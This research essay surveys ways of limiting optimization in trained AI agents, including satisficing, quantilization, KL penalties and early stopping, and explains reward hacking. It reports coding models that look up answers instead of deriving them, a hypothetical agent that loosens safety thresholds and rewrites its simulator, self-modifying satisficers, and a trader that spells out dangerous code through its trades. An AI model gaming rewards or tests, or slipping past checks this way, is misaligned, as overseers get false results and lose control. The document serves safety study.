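# Do limits on optimization pressure hold when AI agents are trained end to end?

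## What does it mean to limit how hard an AI optimizes?

To optimize is to look for the action, answer or setting that scores highest on some measure of success. In most machine learning, engineers choose a score and a training procedure pushes the system towards whatever raises it. Limiting optimization means getting a system to do well on the score without seeking the highest possible value. Researchers call this aim mild optimization. They have proposed several ways to achieve it, and they worked out most of them for idealized agents whose rule for choosing actions can be written in one line.

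Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a standard example. Someone asks a very capable AI agent to paint one car pink. The agent's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars earn nothing, but the agent can never be quite certain that the job is done. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, and some further precaution can always raise the chance, such as a second coat, a spare car or, eventually, galaxies full of pink cars. The person wanted an agent that paints the car and stops. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a similar case in which a system is asked for only 1,000 paperclips and uses every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. They write that people want the system in such cases to "not try so hard".

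### Why pushing on a proxy favours its errors

The pink-car score is a proxy reward, the number that training or selection increases. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want but usually cannot measure in full. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward, or that reduce it.

A proxy would have to be very nearly perfect before designers could safely optimize it without limit, according to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer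 the two rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may randomize freely among behaviours, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem shows that reward hacking is possible, but not how often it happens. For evidence on that, they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

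*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy that correlates well with the truth on a model's normal output but fails when optimized. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The proxy gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that the odd answer has in abundance, so the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's normal output, the proxy's correlation with true acceptability is about 0.88, yet the worst answer gets the highest score. Average acceptability is 0.74 when the model answers normally, but drops to 0.40 when the highest-scoring answer is always chosen. This can happen even if the selection procedure uses no information about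 the flaw. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, keeping whatever scores well can be enough.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes four forms, using height as a proxy for basketball ability. In the regressional form, the proxy contains noise, so choosing the highest proxy score also selects for noise. A random seven-footer, for example, would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. In the extremal form, very high scores come from unusual conditions. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. The causal form is the mistake of someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial form, people game the measure, as when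 hopeful players lie about their height.

Limiting optimization does not help equally with all four forms. If noise is the only problem, Garrabrant notes, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, and holding back only reduces performance. The case for holding back rests mainly on the extremal form. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that this form may not be detectable while selection is weak. They add that the adversarial form needs no outside adversary, because a search through a rich enough space of candidates will find some that amount to strategies for gaming the test.

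Coding models already provide examples. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard problems, nearly every frontier model it tested tried to find the answer instead of deriving it. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

### Policies, training and distance

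A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output. In a language model, the policy is a neural network that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a prompt into probabilities for the text that comes next. Designers set a limit relative to a reference policy, which is a trusted or earlier policy, often the same model before its latest round of training.

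In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, or from another AI acting as judge. For mathematics and code, they often come from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects the result. All of these simplify what people want, so Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect all of them to have exploitable gaps. Training is end to end when it adjusts all the network's weights based on results and nobody specifies how the network should reach its decisions.

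To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers mostly use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes it than the reference did, then average those logarithms over what the new policy does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two outcomes, where the new policy gives the first a probability a and the reference gives it b, the formula is

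KL = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose the probability of the odd answer from the example above rises from 2% to 50%. Then the divergence is 0.5 × ln(25) + 0.5 × ln(0.51), or about 1.27 nats. If the new policy gives the odd answer every time, the divergence is ln(50), or about 3.91 nats. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and infinite if the new policy ever does something that had zero probability under the reference.

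*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a distance between policies to express optimization pressure as a number, λ. The agent adopts the policy that maximizes λ times average proxy reward, minus KL divergence from a baseline policy. At λ = 0 the agent stays at the baseline, and as λ grows it approaches an agent that simply maximizes proxy reward. The same formula can be applied to each of the three answers.

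| Pressure λ | Share of odd answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

Some pressure helps here, because at first the policy mostly shifts from the mediocre ordinary answer to the good one. The odd answer takes over only later. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. Skalse and colleagues point to reinforcement learning experiments with the same pattern, in which the proxy and true rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

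Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, called Goldilocks' law. As long as the proxy may carry some information about the true reward, however little, there exist a proxy and a positive λ that beat the baseline on average. (The proof needs a mild condition: the best uninformed policies must sometimes differ in how well they really do.) Under stronger assumptions, they also show that a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophically badly without a limit. They imagine a coding agent at an electricity company, scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then rewrites the simulator. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so the danger in this example comes from competence. Goldilocks' law shows only that a good λ exists, and finding it takes some knowledge of the true reward,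 which the designers lack.

### Five places to put a limit

Satisficing places the limit in the AI's goal. A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold. For example, it might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of resulting in one pink car, and it would have no reason to prefer a 99.99% chance to a 95% chance.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, changes how an agent chooses among actions. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the reference policy. If the reference policy is what human painters do and q is 1%, the agent picks at random from the 1% of human paint jobs with the highest proxy reward.

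Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a small n means weak optimization.

KL limits restrict how far a model's policy moves from a reference policy. A KL budget sets a maximum divergence, while a KL penalty reduces the reward by the divergence times a coefficient, beta. Marklund and colleagues' λ equals 1/beta.

In early stopping, designers end training before the proxy reward reaches its maximum. Taylor and colleagues class this as an ad hoc kind of mild optimization, since engineers adopted it to stop models from fitting their training data too closely.

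None of the five methods measures optimization itself. Taylor and colleagues remarked in 2016 that nobody yet knew how to, and each method instead uses a quantity that designers can set, such as a number of samples or nats. That quantity may not track what people worry about. Wahi points out that when the quantity is distance from the baseline, a small move can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already close to it, and a large move can go in a direction where the proxy is accurate.

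Mild optimization limits how hard an agent searches for a plan, while low impact limits the plan's side effects on the rest of the world. An agent can have either property without the other. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an agent that tries so hard to minimize its footprint that it builds a weather-control system to stop its own later actions from disturbing the weather. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that builds someone a house and then keeps them out of it, because a person living there would have effects. Conversely, a lazy search might settle on the first workable idea, even one with large side effects, such as self-replicating pink paint. According to Arbital, a safe agent needs both properties. The five methods above aim at mildness, though staying near a trusted reference may also reduce side effects.

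### When nobody wrote the choice rule

Designers of commercial computer games often weaken their programs so that people can enjoy playing against them. In chess, they can do this by capping search depth, the number of moves the program looks ahead. The cap directly limits how hard the program optimizes, and it works because somebody wrote the search and can find the line that sets its depth. In the original analyses of satisficing and quantilization, the agent is likewise a formula and the limit is one of its terms, so anyone can check that it is there.

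A network trained end to end has no such line. Its choice rule is whatever training produced, and, as Wahi puts it, the weights are available but hard to interpret. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-running effort to understand networks' mechanisms in full, and that more of the models' thinking now happens without appearing in their written reasoning. Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Knowing what each neuron responds to would help a lot, but it would not by itself show how a network selects one plan over another.

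This matters because the rule that training produced may itself carry out a search, though how far today's networks do this is partly an open empirical question. Demski and Garrabrant note that optimization often produces something that can look for solutions, rather than a solution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that when training yields a system that is itself an optimizer, the safety properties of the training objective may not carry over to it.

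A limit on outputs or training can hold exactly as stated without limiting the computation inside the network. A KL penalty depends only on output probabilities, so two networks with identical probabilities receive the same penalty, even if one follows a habit and the other compares a thousand plans and picks one. A threshold in the training reward means that improvement beyond it earns no more reward, but it doesn't create a threshold inside the network. Early stopping freezes the weights, along with whatever search they already perform. Limiting outputs or training could still be enough, if an agent whose behaviour stays close to something safe is safe however it arrives at that behaviour. But an internal search could also find the few harmful actions that the limit still permits.

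## Does aiming for “good enough” limit what a trained agent does?

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people have limited time and attention, so they usually settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. An AI agent that satisfices would seem to have no reason to fill galaxies with pink cars, but that depends on what "good enough" applies to, because an agent is never certain what its plans will lead to.

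### Three ways to set a target

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and its designers want nine. They could cap its utility, which measures how much an outcome is worth to it. Every outcome with nine or more paperclips is then worth 9, and the agent maximizes its average utility, E[min(paperclips, 9)]. They could instead set a threshold on expected utility, so the agent accepts any plan that makes at least nine paperclips on average (E[paperclips] ≥ 9). Or they could give it an aspiration range, so it accepts any plan whose average number of paperclips falls between two limits, such as 8 and 11.

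The cap fails for the same reason as the pink-car score. The agent can always slightly raise the probability that it has nine paperclips. More generally, according to Arbital, an agent will use up all available energy if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more unit of energy. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a capped agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has.

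A threshold on expected utility removes that pressure. The agent can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the threshold also allows gambles that a capped agent would refuse. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is 10, which meets the threshold, but the agent will almost certainly make none.

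More importantly, the threshold permits extreme plans, though it doesn't require them. An agent that needs only a 95% chance of a pink car can still choose a plan with a 99.999999% chance, whatever that plan involves. The same problem arises with the language model that has three possible answers, with proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 and true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Always giving the first answer, the good one, meets a threshold of 0.62, but so does always giving the third, the odd one, which has less than half the true reward. The choice between acceptable options therefore depends on something other than the threshold, which can be a rule somebody chose in a hand-written agent but is whatever training produced in a trained network.

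An aspiration range of 0.60 to 0.62 would rule out always giving the odd answer, but it would still allow a policy that gives the odd answer 81% of the time and the mediocre one 19% of the time, for an average true reward of about 0.44. An upper limit on the proxy excludes the most extreme policies, but it does not separate good policies from bad ones among those that remain.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

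Armstrong argues that a satisficer, an agent that aims only to reach a threshold of expected utility, may become a maximizer if it can modify itself. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer. Instead of carrying out a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold itself, a satisficer could therefore become a maximizer and let the maximizer carry it out. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily edit itself. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless someone has programmed in very good rules against this change.

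A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the nine and get ten, so it would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

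Another commenter replied that an agent that picks a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this as support for his argument, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in cases like Sally's. Others asked why an agent that already expects to meet its threshold would change anything. Armstrong answered that an agent content to stay as it is forever would never get anything done. Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold doesn't help either, because it could blind itself or switch itself off so that bad news never lowered its expectations.

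I think the argument establishes less than its conclusion.

It shows that a satisficer can accept becoming a maximizer, and in Sally's case must, but it doesn't show how often an agent with several acceptable options would choose this one. Arbital describes the weakness more cautiously by distinguishing two properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of deciding, and reflectively stable if it would also reject replacing it. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it would accept building another satisficer, but it isn't reflectively stable because it may just as readily accept building a maximizer.

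A network whose weights stay fixed cannot rewrite itself, though it may be able to delegate to a stronger optimizer. Arbital's concern also covers much smaller steps. At many points in an agent's thinking, choosing the highest-ranked option is as easy as choosing any good one, and a threshold on the final result does not favour either choice.

Another commenter pointed out that an aspiration range gives the agent a reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied that this agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. His objection matters if the agent maximizes its chance of ending up inside the range, because it would then keep checking its work, as the capped agent does. The agent avoids this only if the range applies to the average outcome and it accepts any plan whose average falls inside the range.

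### What training does with a pass-or-fail reward

A verifier that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail caps the reward, since no output can earn more than 1. But training still maximizes the average reward, which on a given prompt is p, the probability that the model's answer passes. Raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999 therefore still counts as an improvement, as in the pink car example.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms adjust the weights in the direction that increases some rising function of p, the probability that the model's answer passes the verifier. For REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the function is p itself. For a method that trains only on the passing answers, it is close to log p. For GRPO, which compares answers within a group, it is close to the arcsine of √p. If the network is flexible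 enough, all of these functions have the same optimum, in which the model puts all its probability on answers that pass, including any that fool the verifier.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and the verifier scores them. Each answer then gets a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If seven answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 0.38 and the failing one about −2.65. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight fail, which is one reason a model must already succeed sometimes before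 this kind of training can help.

Learning on a prompt therefore stalls only when all the answers in a group score alike. At p = 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight pass in full, and the other 8% contain a failure and push p higher. At p = 0.999, fewer than 1% of groups contain a failure. Progress slows because failures become rare, not because the model has reached a level judged sufficient. Since the model uses the same weights for every prompt, groups with mixed results on hard prompts can also keep changing how it answers easy ones.

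Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards works against satisficing. In Davis and Recht's idealized version of GRPO, the slope of the function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's pass rate. The slope is 2 when the model passes half the time and about 32 when it passes 99.9% of the time. REINFORCE has a slope of 1 at every pass rate, so GRPO gives much more weight than REINFORCE to further improvement when the model is already close to perfect.

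The cap also does not restrict how the model earns full reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) analyses a set-up in which the reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning earns the same reward of 1 as a response with sound reasoning.

### Capping the average instead

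Designers could apply the cap to the average reward rather than to each output. Let R be the proxy reward and c the threshold. Training would then maximize min(E[R], c). While the average is below c, this has the same gradient as ordinary training, so the weights take the same steps. Once the average passes c, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. The result is a policy that ordinary training would have passed through anyway, and engineers could get the same one by saving the weights when the average proxy reward first crossed c. In other words, it is early stopping based on the proxy. (In practice, engineers estimate the average from samples, so the policy would drift a little around the crossing point.)

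A different objective penalizes distance from c on either side, which is closer to an aspiration range.

| What training maximizes | When the average is below c | When the average is above c |
|---|---|---|
| Average of capped rewards, E[min(R, c)] | Pushes up outputs that score below c | Still pushes up outputs that score below c |
| Capped average, min(E[R], c) | Pushes the average up | Does nothing |
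| Closeness to a target, −(E[R] − c)² | Pushes the average up | Pushes the average down |

Capping the average proxy reward limits how much of it the model gains, but the effect on true reward depends heavily on the cap c, and choosing c is a separate problem. As optimization pressure on the three-answer model rises, the true reward is near its peak when the average proxy reward reaches 0.62, but by 0.634 the odd answer dominates.

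### Agents built to reach a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an aspiration-based agent designed with safety in mind. The user specifies which average totals are acceptable for one or more quantities. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent computes its policy from a complete model of its environment instead of learning it, and the environment must have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one.

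With a single quantity, the planner works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest average totals that each action could still lead to. At each step, the agent may pick any candidate action. If that action would take the average out of range, the agent sometimes takes a counteracting action instead. For example, if the target is 5, the chosen action leads to at least 8 and the counteracting action leads to at most 2, the agent can aim for 8 half the time and 2 the other half. Dima and colleagues prove that the average meets the user's target if that target is feasible. The guarantee covers only the average, and the agent in this example never gets 5. They suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low.

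Dima and colleagues apply the tie-breaker where the agent has freedom to pick candidate actions. The agent can favour actions that stay close to a default policy, or that avoid states from which it could throw the environment into disorder. They advise against fully minimizing or maximizing any of these safety criteria, since that would bring back the problem they set out to avoid. They also say that reinforcement learning could replace the exact calculations, and that early experiments with a single quantity look promising. However, a learned version would need estimates of the highest total available, so part of the system would have to learn what a maximizer could achieve.

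Other researchers have trained satisficing agents to make exploration more efficient, with no safety aim. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024) gave a target level of reward to a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each action. The agent explores while it falls short of the target and explores less once it has found an action that exceeds it. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps and earns one point per step, they set the target at 195, and their agent scored higher than the standard versions they compared it with. This is a good result for exploration, but the target does little to restrain the agent, which still maximizes once the target is met by favouring the action with the highest estimated value.

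*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) has a similar purpose. Its agent looks for actions that are easy to identify and not too far below the best one. A single setting adjusts the agent's behavior between choosing actions uniformly at random and always choosing the action it currently estimates to be best. The method limits how much reward the agent may give up, but not how strongly it optimizes.

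Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of thresholds against reward hacking in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward was for similar wording to a human's reply, and the other was for similar intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity as the true reward. When they trained on either proxy alone, the true reward rose and then fell. They called the turning points proxy points and used them as thresholds.

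Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring both proxies to hit their thresholds on average. This is a sensible way to choose among policies that reach the targets, because it favours those that have changed least. During training, the method increases the weight on a proxy that is too low. If a proxy is too high, its weight can become negative, which pushes the proxy back down.

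This method beat ordinary training with a KL penalty on the true reward, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. A version that treated the thresholds only as minimums did almost as well, but it drifted past the intent threshold, which Moskovitz and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. A version that maximized both proxies below a ceiling stayed under it but did worse, probably because training was less stable. Setting the thresholds 10% lower made the true reward level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful.

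These results show that a learned policy can be made to hold a target, at least on average in a small model. But the results depend on the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues needed it to find the thresholds, and they acknowledge that all their methods require some access to it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the approach as a baseline with one learned reward model, and again set the threshold by comparing proxy scores with a trusted "gold" model.

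More recent work on language models applies thresholds while the model is writing, without retraining it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which steers the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) to maximize one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold on average. On one safety dataset, it beat the best earlier method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, while meeting the harmlessness threshold. The evidence for the threshold is a test in which GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, on a scale from −36 to 0. But those responses came from ordinary sampling, and steering hard for helpfulness could favour harmful responses that are wrongly scored at −12 or above. SITAlign also aims for "good enough" only on the secondary rewards and still maximizes the main one, though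 with a KL penalty.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning, keeping a safety score above a threshold as the model reasons. This is meant to avoid the overcautious answers that maximizing the score might produce. The method's effectiveness is limited by how well the scoring model judges safety.

Researchers can also give a language model a target as part of its task and test whether it sticks to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with simple simulations based on biology and economics. Some included homeostatic targets, which are levels to maintain, as a body maintains its temperature. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that in various scenarios the models ignored the targets and defaulted to unbounded maximization. They argue that the models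 were not simply losing track of the context, because the failures systematically resembled those of runaway optimizers. Newer models may do better than those tested in 2025.

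## What does quantilization guarantee, and what happened when networks were trained to do it?

A satisficing threshold determines which options are acceptable, but not which of them the agent takes. A quantilizer chooses at random, which makes it possible to prove something about harms that nobody thought to specify.

### The rule and its cost bound

Let p(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. A q-quantilizer ranks all actions by proxy reward and goes down the list until the actions it has passed add up to a reference probability of q. It then draws one of them at random, with probability

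P(a) = p(a)/q,

and never takes an action from further down. The last action may only partly fit, in which case it gets whatever probability remains. (If several actions tie for last place, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remainder among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.) With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, though one confined to actions that the reference policy sometimes takes.

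Actions above the cut get exactly p(a)/q, the action at the cut gets at most that, and the rest get nothing. So P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action, which is a probability-ratio cap of 1/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, in any units, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The proof uses no information about c, so the bound holds even for harms the designers did not anticipate.

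Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and the reference policy takes each of them 0.1% of the time. The action with the highest proxy reward is a disaster. A maximizer takes it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 actions, so it takes the disaster 1% of the time, ten times as often as the reference policy. If the disaster does 1,000 units of harm and the other actions do none, the expected harm is 1,000 for the maximizer, 10 for the quantilizer and 1 for the reference policy. *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's workshop paper on quantilization by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the factor for a 0.01-quantilizer as 100. In general, a q-quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy would, and this includes delegating its job to a maximizer.

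The same rule applies to the language model with three possible answers, where the odd answer has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward.

| q | Share of odd answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At q = 0.5 the quantilizer does much better than the reference policy, because it never gives the mediocre answer and gives the odd one only twice as often. At q = 0.02 it gives only the odd answer. The bound still holds, but it has no effect, because the reference policy gives the odd answer 2% of the time and the bound allows a 50-fold increase, which is 100%.

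### In what sense quantilizing is optimal

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the harm turns out to be. Many other rules could give the same guarantee, but Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward of them all.

Any rule that meets the guarantee for every possible harm must cap each action's probability at 1/q times its reference probability. If a rule exceeded that cap for some action, and that action were the only harmful one, the rule's expected harm would be more than 1/q times the reference policy's. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward the cap allows, because it raises the top-ranked action's probability to its limit, then the next one's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

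It is easy to read too much into this result because, as a commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* pointed out, almost any sensible way of restraining a policy is optimal for some worst-case problem. The result's relevance depends on whether the worst case resembles the trouble that designers expect. Taylor's worst case puts all the harm on the one action whose probability the agent has raised most. That would be too pessimistic if errors in the proxy were scattered at random, but much less so for reward hacking, where the errors affect the very actions a maximizer would choose.

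### Which errors the guarantee covers

The cost bound assumes that harm is never negative, and this assumption matters. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, which covers everything the designers left out. Human demonstrations serve as the reference policy. Carey assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k, reasoning that teachers should at least show what they forget to write down. Carey then asks which strategy guarantees the highest true reward for each possible range of the hidden part.

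| What the proxy may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilize | Average proxy reward of the top fraction, minus k/q |
| Gains of any size, losses up to c | Imitate or maximize, whichever comes out higher | Demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k, or highest proxy reward minus c |
| Gains and losses of any size | Imitate | Demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k |

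Hidden gains spoil the guarantee because a quantilizer discards some actions. If one of the discarded actions had an enormous hidden gain, the demonstrators' average could be acceptable even if every action the quantilizer kept had the full hidden loss c. A maximizer risks the same loss but collects more proxy reward. If losses have no limit either, a huge gain among the discarded actions can offset a huge loss among the kept ones in the average, and the quantilizer's guarantee disappears.

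Taylor raised the same difficulty in terms of butterfly effects. Ordinary human actions might each turn out very well or very badly in the long run, and the good and harm might roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer could keep most of the harm but lose the benefit. So the guarantee suits tasks where the worst that people ordinarily do is mild and the proxy leaves out only things that can go wrong. It is much less suited to an agent with broad, lasting influence.

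Carey also shows, following Taylor, that some simpler compromises between imitation and reward fail to limit hidden loss. For example, an agent could choose the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, like the force on a joint, any one exact action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so no cap applies to the agent's choice and its hidden loss could be unlimited. The rule therefore requires the agent to draw its actions from a distribution.

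Even where quantilizing is the right strategy, someone has to choose q, and the best choice depends on how bad the hidden harm could be. If the 1,000 equally likely actions in the earlier example have proxy rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q averages about 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q. For a disaster with a harm of 10, k is 0.01 and the best q is about 0.14, which guarantees 0.86, compared with 0.49 for imitation. If the harm is 100, the best q rises to about 0.45 and the guarantee falls to 0.55. If the harm is 1,000, the best q is 1, which means the agent should imitate.

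In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen proposes giving the agent information about how reliable its learned goal is and using a mathematical bound on that reliability to set q. He also argues that training objectives that push a learned planner towards this kind of restraint are easy to write. But the bound would have to hold for the rare, high-scoring actions where the proxy is most likely to be wrong.

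### One choice or many

The cost bound applies to a single draw. An agent that acts repeatedly can quantilize its whole plan once or quantilize each step separately, and the two are far from equivalent.

Taylor's example has two games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that number, and the reference policy chooses uniformly. With q = 12.5%, an agent that quantilizes the two choices together draws uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up one eighth of the possible pairs. An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws each number from between 0.875 and 1, so its pairs fill a square that covers one sixty-fourth of the possible pairs. If all the harm lies in that square, the joint quantilizer does 8 times the reference policy's expected harm and the separate one does 64 times.

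An agent that quantilizes n choices separately can make an outcome up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. A language model that wrote 100 tokens and quantilized each one at q = 0.5 could make a particular text 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. If it quantilized the whole response at q = 0.5, no text could become more than twice as likely.

The smaller factor applies again if each choice adds its own harm regardless of the others. That assumption is natural but can be badly wrong. Taylor imagines an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its reference policy. A computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could use its trades to spell out the source code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin flip, yet the reference policy would almost never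 produce that sequence.

Vanessa Kosoy worked out the additive case in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018). A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. Kosoy includes the unknown harm in the reward as a penalty at each step and gives an algorithm that computes the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. The model could handle the stock trader only if each state recorded the whole file so far, and the number of possible files doubles every minute.

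### An agent that learns where the rewards are

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied quantilization to an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment. Some states are corrupt, meaning the agent observes the wrong reward there. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward. The agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

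Say that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that at most m of the N states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that high rewards are common, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of states worth δ or more for every δ. The list then has at least (1 − δ)N entries, of which at most m are corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

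The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can end up with almost no true reward.

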